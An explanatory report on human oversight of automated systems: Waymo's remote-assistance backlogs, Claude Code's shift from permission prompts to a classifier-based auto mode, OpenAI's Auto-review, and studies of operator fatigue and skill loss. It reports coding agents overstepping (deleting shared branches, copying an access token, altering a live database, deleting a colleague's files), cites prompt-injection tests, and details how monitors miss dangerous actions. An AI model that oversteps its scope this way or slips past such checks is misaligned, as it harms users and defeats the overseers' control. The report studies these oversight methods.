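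However, a stop counts as an immobilisation only if somebody then has to retrieve the car or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms that the term depends on this manual intervention. If a car blocks a junction for 20 minutes, receives advice and drives away, the stop does not seem to qualify. Of the 1,593 stops in the blackout, perhaps only the 63 or so that ended in a retrieval would have appeared in the reports. The reporting form makes this reading less certain, because it lists a command from a remote assistant among the ways to clear a car from the lane.

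The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars, or to operate in a smaller area or for fewer hours. It can act at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars repeatedly blocked streets in 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut. A smaller fleet sends fewer requests. But a backlog forms in a few minutes, and an official is unlikely to learn of it and issue an order that quickly, so the power is more useful for making a company fix a known weakness than for stopping a surge in progress.

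### Whether any rule sets staffing ratios or surge capacity

The rules for remote staff do not set a ratio of agents to cars, limit how long a car may wait for an answer, or require a reserve for emergencies. A company must describe to the DMV how it assigns requests and how it calculates the number of agents it needs at a given time, but the rules set no standard that these methods must meet.

Earlier drafts went further. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, welcomed a version that included staffing ratios. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that a draft would have made companies assess a maximum number of vehicles and describe it to the department.

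A fixed ratio of cars to agents would have been easy to enforce, but the load on agents can change while the ratio stays the same. In the worked example, each agent has 43 cars in both cases, yet the load is 36% on a normal day and 167% at the start of the blackout. A ratio strict enough for the blackout would leave most agents idle for the rest of the year, and underload reduces attention. The ratio would also soon be out of date if, as Waymo reports, its cars need less help per mile each year.

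A limit on waiting time would work better, because a company could meet it with more staff, fewer requests or fewer cars on the road. The limit would need to apply to the busiest minutes, because a surge could go unnoticed in a monthly average, as the alarm flood at the Toledo refinery did. It should also cover the time a car is stopped in traffic, so that a company gains nothing by closing requests without resolving them.

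The DMV can already ask for evidence through the safety case that a company must submit to get a permit. A safety case is a structured argument that the company's vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. It must describe what triggers requests for remote assistance, how long responses take, and how the company tests its plans for incidents, for example through simulations or rehearsals. The DMV could ask for a rehearsal in which a third of a city's traffic signals fail at once, though the rules do not require this test. Companies can ask to keep confidential details out of the public version of the safety case.

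The rules define the safe fallback, a "minimal risk condition", as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not continue its trip. One car stopped at a junction with its hazard lights on may meet that definition, but hundreds of cars stopped this way can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient even if none of them crashes. Tests of the fallback therefore have to include many cars using it at once.

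## From permission prompts to automatic review in Claude Code

Waymo's remote staff fell behind when hundreds of cars requested help at once. A coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, can wear down one person without any surge by asking for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approved 97% of such requests in 2026. When Anthropic put one dangerous command into each of 1,053 test sessions, people stopped 13.6% of the commands, while a second AI model stopped 89%. Since August 2026, that model has taken over most approvals by default.

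### Why a coding agent asks for permission

Claude Code works on the user's computer, with access to files, the network and the command line. To fix a failing test, it might read a dozen files, edit two of them, install a package and run the tests. The user can easily undo an edit, but not the deletion of a file that has no backup or an upload to a public website.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the original safeguard. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were programmers who could judge a command for themselves.

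Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log in which the agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Each time, the agent was trying to finish the task and went further than the user intended. A permission prompt makes the agent wait for the user's answer before taking such an action, but this delays the work when the user is slow to respond and gives no protection when the user approves carelessly.

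### How approval fatigue develops

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer one permission request after another. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of releasing Claude Code. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, the user has to read for nearly three hours to find a dangerous one, and every harmless prompt along the way makes reading seem less necessary.

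Users approved 93% of prompts in March 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 97% by August. The company acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Its better evidence of careless approval is that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but 3% of individual requests. This comparison is imperfect because users also reject plans to request changes to them.

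Independent studies have found similar results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, it was 70%, compared with 43% among those who did not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These self-reports do not show cause, but they give little reason to think that warning people about the risks would be enough.

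*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers a related task, the review of code that AI agents submit to shared projects. Across 11,429 reviews by 400 people, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

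*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that learns from past approvals what a user will allow could therefore turn a tired user's habits into permanent permissions.

### Rules that switch the prompts off

Many Claude Code users had already automated some approvals themselves by writing allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

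The 5% and 43% may be shares of all these users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a sweeping one, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about half did. At some point, 62% of users had turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

These users had avoided the requests by giving up oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of these cases, and in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically. Some users accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

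### Four ways to control an agent

| Design | Who decides, and when | What still reaches the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | The user, just before the action | Every file change and command | Approval fatigue |
| Fixed allow-rules | The user, in advance, by type of command | Anything no rule covers | A broad rule also lets dangerous commands through |
| Sandbox | The user or an administrator, in advance, by what the agent can reach | Requests to go outside the boundary | New tools need setting up, and harm inside the boundary is still possible |
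| Auto mode | A second model, just before the action | Repeated blocks, and actions the user wants to confirm | The model misjudges some actions |

A sandbox is an isolated workspace that the operating system enforces. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files in the project folder but gives it no network access unless somebody grants it. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. It also works even if nobody judges the agent's intentions correctly, because an agent cannot leak a password that was never in the sandbox.

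An allow-rule is weaker because it checks how a command begins, not what it does. The sandbox takes upkeep, since each new tool needs configuring and much ordinary work requires network access. An agent can also ruin the project it is working on from inside the sandbox. Auto mode, which can run alongside the sandbox, needs less configuration and can check an action against what the user asked for, but it is sometimes wrong.

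### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's documentation and its engineering account describe the following sequence:

1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code, and restores them when the user leaves the mode.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later.
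3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, the second model. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions.
4. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it would block, it considers the action again, this time with step-by-step reasoning.
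5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification and can approve the action after all.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. When the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

The second look in step 4 reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full process. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the second look raised the share the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated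 something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Chance false alarms would rarely reach the limits in step 6. If the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions independently, it would block three in a row about once in 16 million runs of three, and it would take 5,000 actions on average to reach 20 blocks. A return to manual approval therefore usually means that the agent keeps trying for the same forbidden result or that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which Anthropic names as the usual cause. The user then gets a rare request with a specific reason behind it, which is easier to take seriously than one of many routine prompts.

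When the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. This default is safer than the similar one in Patriot's Weapon Safe feature, because a coding agent normally loses only time by waiting.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then had auto mode judge the same commands.

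Anthropic published four counts. People blocked 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode blocked 800 that a person had approved, and people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

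Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. If a person had also reviewed each command, and either the person or auto mode could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Human review would have added 0.6 percentage points, but the person would still have had to answer every prompt.

People also did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, catching 5% of them, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If human and automatic errors had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses instead of six. Commands that were hard for the model seem to have been hard for people too, so combining the two checks helped less than their separate scores would suggest.

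Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the experiment's most direct evidence of approval fatigue, though fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Testers who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late prompts may have gone disproportionately to people who were careless from the start. Anthropic does not say how it chose when each dangerous command would appear.

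Fatigue within the session also cannot explain why people missed about 83% of the commands near the beginning. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" at work, and others may not have understood what they read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports of damaged files in which the prompts were uninformative, typically because they showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A programmer can approve a harmless-looking command to run a script without knowing what the script contains. Fewer prompts would help with fatigue, but prompts like these would also need to state the commands' consequences.

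The testers had no projects of their own at risk. Someone who could lose a month's work might read more closely, though pressure to finish real work could make them read less closely. The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, which suits a classifier built around a list of dangerous actions. Anthropic ran the comparison and benefits commercially when its agent can work longer without stopping. Its report *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

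The 0.6 points apply to people who review every action. A person who saw only the few actions a classifier flagged as doubtful would have more time for each one and less reason to expect it to be harmless. Anthropic's experiment did not test that arrangement.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

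These percentages cover only flagged sessions, which are not a random sample of all sessions. The manual percentage is about 2.6 times the auto-mode one, so if the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged each kind of session.

Users also choose their mode, and some keep manual approval for the work where mistakes would do the most harm. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when an agent is changing production systems and checks each action by hand. Manual sessions may therefore contain more chances to do serious damage. But auto-mode sessions can run for hours and include many more actions, which would make auto mode look worse in a per-session comparison. A fair test would assign the mode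 at random for similar tasks and count harm per action as well as per session.

### What automatic review misses

Independent tests have concentrated on ambiguous instructions, where auto mode does much worse. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks with a clear goal but unclear limits, such as cleaning up files without saying which ones. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that the classifier doesn't review edits inside the project, which made up 37% of the actions that changed something. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of those that went too far. This result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because these tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

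In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to find out why such checks fail. They tested newer versions of Claude Code, along with OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files but did not say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

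Of 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying which files or systems the agent was allowed to change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the limits stated |
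|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when a designer just makes a checker stricter or more lenient. Switching to a stronger model did not reduce both. Claude Code's misses fell with a stronger checker, but only because that model refused to give its reasoned verdict on any action, and the software treats a refusal as a block. The stronger checker also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

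The figures for Claude Code rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions. Three checks of those actions under the original requests produced 13, 10 and 16 misses, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also wrote the added sentences from the answer key, whereas a real user may leave something out.

When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated from the start, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Asking the user about limits once before the work begins could therefore replace many approvals during it. It would also let the user state unwritten rules, which the classifier cannot work out. Users can apply such rules at a permission prompt too, but only if they notice that the files in the command belong to someone else.

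### OpenAI's reviewer and the case for hard limits

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. The agent works in a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to go outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Outcome | Actions |
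|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests. At ten seconds each, that would take two hours, while answering three requests takes half a minute. The sandbox removed most of the possible requests, and the reviewer removed nearly all the rest. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer, and that it offers no guarantee against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

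Simon Willison, a programmer who writes independently about AI tools, accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts. But Willison (2026) points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in something it reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. In separate tests by Apollo Research, improvements to the classifier reduced the share of artificial attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

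Willison wants more independent confirmation and prefers to run agents where they cannot reach anything they could badly damage. His preference makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible. If an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions and a reviewer has an 89% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is about 90%. A sandbox without access to the live database stops all 20 attempts to damage it. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and describes automatic review as one of several overlapping defences.

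### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

Claude Code can also ask the user to approve a whole plan. In this mode, the agent reads files and explores the problem but normally cannot edit the code until the user agrees. The user can approve the plan and let auto mode review each action, approve it but check each edit by hand, or send it back with changes.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the agent's goal. A developer may not recognise that one line of code will alter a customer database, but will probably object to seeing that change in a plan. One decision on a plan can also cover dozens of actions, much as one tactic directed several drones in the OFFSET exercises. However, the agent may not follow the approved plan, and a short plan may leave out a harmful step.

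Developers' preferences fit this approach. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Risky or destructive commands were a less common reason (34%). When asked where an agent should pause, 65% chose changes to critical or security-sensitive code and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the direction of the work instead of each step, which is effective only if they notice when the agent goes wrong.

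*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several alternatives to approving each action, including reviewing plans, having agents report when they are uncertain, and having them flag irreversible steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the permission prompt should show whether the user can undo an action. The prompt for deleting a file that has a backup would then look different from the prompt for deleting one that doesn't.

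All these proposals treat attention as something to ration. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second requests more oversight but can be less safe, because the reviewer stops reading. The best number is somewhere between none and all of the actions, depending on how quickly the particular reviewer's attention declines and how well the system picks which actions to send. Deliberate friction might change how quickly attention declines.

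### The extension to other Claude apps

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on individual and small-team plans, and later extended this to every plan. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published safety figures cover only Claude Code. Many users of the other apps are not programmers, and their agents send messages, arrange travel or sort documents.

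Messages to other people are a difficult case, because the sender cannot take them back and software may not recognise what would embarrass or offend. Garner Health, a healthcare company, uses auto mode throughout, but its platform engineering manager told Vorwerck that he had set it not to approve emails and chat messages by itself.

The closest independent evidence about such users is less favourable to automatic review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of everyday tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third wrote standing rules such as "never spend money" or "ask before deleting".

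Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Yan's figures imply that they stopped about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 54% for automatic review and 60% for approval of each action. The gap between the last two is well within the study's margin of error. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions through prompts. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules.

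People who approved each action in Yan's experiment did far better than Anthropic's testers, and differences in experimental design may explain much of the gap. Yan's participants saw 18 requests, described without technical commands, and should have refused more than a third of them, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of routine ones. Neither experiment shows how well people would judge a short list of plainly worded requests after a classifier had removed the routine ones, which is closer to what users of the other apps will now receive.

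## Proposals to keep the overseers of automation attentive and in practice

Automatic review and better filtering leave operators with fewer requests. The main objection is that operators who seldom receive requests lose the skill and awareness they need to handle a serious one. Experiments support part of this objection, showing that people's attention wanders when automation does the work and that they often miss errors in work that looks finished. Evidence that experienced professionals lose skill by using AI is much weaker.

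### Bainbridge's argument of 1983

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about process plants, argues that automation can make an operator's job harder:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions. After a long period of only monitoring, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target.
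3. Operators also need to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily the more often they use it.
4. They need an up-to-date picture of the process as well, which takes time to build. Operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to form one.
5. Monitoring is a poor way to stay ready. Citing experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour without losing effective attention.
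6. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual and less other work.

The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. This lack of practice can stay hidden for years if the first people to monitor a plant used to run it by hand and still have those skills.

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training should teach general strategies. Bainbridge also warns that making operators keep a log does little to keep them attentive, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would keep operators busy, but they would stop trusting it.

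The need to keep operators in practice does not justify keeping every request. Bainbridge notes that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience, but responding to those alarms requires them to think about the process and control it. A programmer who approves a hundred routine commands gets no practice in diagnosing faults or recovering from them.

### AI agents and the feedback loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans and explanations faster than they can review them. Someone who learns a task with an agent from the start may also never learn to do it alone, whereas the first plant monitors Bainbridge described had run the process by hand.

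Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop in which a tired operator approves a poor plan because it reads well. If the developer uses that approval in training as a sign of success, the agent learns to produce plans that are easy to skim. Operators then examine the plans even less, which makes the next round of training data worse.

Suppose an agent submits 100 plans, ten of them flawed, and operators approve all the good ones. An alert operator rejects eight flawed plans, so about 2% of the approved plans are flawed. A tired operator rejects only two, and the share rises to about 8%. Training on the tired operator's approvals rewards four times as many flawed plans, although the approval rate has risen only from 92% to 98%.

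Mitchell and colleagues predict this loop but do not show it happening in a deployed agent. It depends on developers using approvals in training without checking them against an independent measure of quality. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. They see this as a further loss of human correction, but it would also weaken the loop, because human approvals would matter less.

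One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and following a plan while it runs is harder than judging a document. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

### Proposals for developers, organisations and commanders

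Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction, meaning pauses at chosen points that make people think. An operator might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation or, before approving a serious action, say what evidence would change their mind. Displays could present a finished piece of work as one set of changes and direct attention to the parts that need judgement.

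Organisations would train people to notice their own fatigue, enforce breaks, and rotate staff between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Operators would also regularly do the underlying work without AI. Managers would drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and would not let people approve work they benefit from.

Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output and give operators who miss them a break or retraining. One shift provides little evidence for such a decision. With two planted errors per shift, an operator who normally catches 90% will miss at least one in 19% of shifts, while an operator who normally catches half will find both in 25%. The difference becomes clear over 20 shifts, when the first operator will have caught about 36 of the 40 planted errors and the second about 20. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such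 monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

In *Losing the Loop*, a proposal for military command published by the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) emphasize fixed procedure more. The views are their own, not the university's. They divide autonomy into five levels. At the third, where a machine carries out limited tasks under supervision, they consider passive monitoring insufficient and call for "structured intervention points and enforced review cycles". People would have to take part in any decision that crossed a defined escalation threshold, and they would be more deeply involved in riskier missions. At the highest level, control shifts to testing before deployment and limits set by doctrine.

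Unlike Mitchell and colleagues, Annett and Giordano say little about fatigue or how skills fade, and they do not specify how often reviews should happen. Like Patriot's Weapon Safe feature, a compulsory checkpoint ensures that someone answers, but not that they think carefully first.

### Experiments on attention and lost skill

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what kind of thing the pilot was thinking about. Pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 6.9% when they flew by hand from the basic instruments.

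The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even though only two practised with all the aids off. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Without the navigation computer, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in five of 32 cases. Performance on the mental tasks was related to how much the pilots' minds wandered when they used automation. This is only a correlation among 16 pilots, but it suggests that practice should concentrate more on diagnosis and planning than on hand control.

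The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors' centres introduced it, 1,443 in total. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections to the study, including that the two groups of patients differed and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

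A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

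The Norwegian result is stronger evidence because the trial was prospective and larger, although it had no control group that never used AI. The margin of error for experienced doctors still includes a drop of about five percentage points. The AI also did not improve their detection while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

In randomised experiments, people who learned or practised with AI did worse without it shortly afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning. In the better-controlled of two experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, while the others solved 77%. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved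 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison does not show that asking for answers caused the lower scores. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, so some of the drop may be due to lower effort.

Results for other kinds of learning are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. It also describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores and most of the gain lasted a week. The gains were mostly among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that lower scores soon after AI use do not establish lasting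 skill loss. Most of these findings also concern people learning a skill, while Bainbridge worried mainly about experts who stop using one.

### Experiments on making people think

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Some faults caused a test failure, while others stayed hidden because the code passed the tests. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults, and in 79% of the misses they were highly confident that their solution was correct. More skilled programmers caught more of the faults, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Practice in the underlying work therefore seems more useful than practice in supervising agents.

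A visible failure made participants more alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed those 11 tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If alertness fades that quickly, an occasional planted error will not keep an operator alert for a whole shift. The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so familiarity with the tasks could explain some of the gain.

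Tests of deliberate friction have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in single decisions, making people commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, or withholding information at first, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three ways of forcing people to think did not reduce bias.

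Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions meant to make people think harder about AI plans for writing tasks. The experiment had 214 participants in four groups. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who examined assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that such questions help people catch more errors.

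A better display may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Some direct evidence supports practice outside live work. *What should I do now* reports that 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster in emergencies after virtual-reality refreshers. The sample was small, and trainees may respond differently from experts whose skills have faded.

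| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Questions or pauses before approval | Tested, with mixed results; no clear benefit for AI plans in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues |
| Displays that restore awareness | Tested; errors found faster but not more accurately |
| Practice outside live operation | Tested on a small group of trainees, with good results |
| Feedback on missed errors | Detection rose in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, but without a comparison group |
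| Rotation, breaks and training to notice fatigue | Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research but give no test results for people who oversee AI agents |
| Compulsory checkpoints and review cycles | Annett and Giordano report no test |

### How added prompts bring back overload

A question that makes operators think is itself a request that takes time to answer. Suppose an operator receives 60 requests an hour and spends 40 seconds on each, which takes up 67% of the operator's time. Adding a 20-second question to every request raises this to 100%, and the operator can no longer keep up. Adding a two-minute question to each of the three most serious requests in the hour, and to no others, raises it to 77%.

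People can also learn to answer the extra question without thinking, as the operators Bainbridge described could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. Participants in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues found two kinds of question together more mentally demanding than the assumptions question alone. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the most effective interventions were often those people found frustrating. Users who can switch such questions off may do so, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

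Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. They treat expert attention as scarce and propose limits on what an agent may do alone, so that only decisions that need human judgement reach a person. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that in software development people should keep authority over high-stakes judgements while agents do more of the rest. Their position is compatible with removing routine requests, as long as operators get their practice some other way.

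### One operator's shift, as an illustration

One possible compromise is to send operators a few substantial requests and have them practise outside live operation. The schedule below illustrates this with invented figures. In it, an operator supervises AI agents that maintain a company's servers, and a colleague covers the live desk whenever she is away from it.

| Time | Activity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
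| 08:00–08:20 | Handover | Build a picture of the current state |
| 08:20–09:50 | Live desk | Judge plans and serious actions |
| 09:50–10:05 | Break | Rest |
| 10:05–10:50 | Repair a fault on a test system without AI | Keep up diagnosis and recovery skills |
| 10:50–11:05 | Handover | Update the picture |
| 11:05–12:35 | Live desk | Judge plans and serious actions |
| 12:35–13:15 | Lunch | Rest |
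| 13:15–14:00 | Review past agent actions, some with planted errors | Practise finding mistakes |
| 14:00–14:15 | Handover | Update the picture |
| 14:15–15:45 | Live desk | Judge plans and serious actions |
| 15:45–16:00 | Feedback on the day's practice | Learn from missed errors |

At the live desk she receives four requests an hour and spends eight minutes on each, a load of 53%, which is within the 40% to 70% range from the first section. Alarms monitor the system continuously, so she does not have to watch a quiet screen. The planted errors appear only in the review of past work, which avoids Bainbridge's objection that they would make the live system less reliable.

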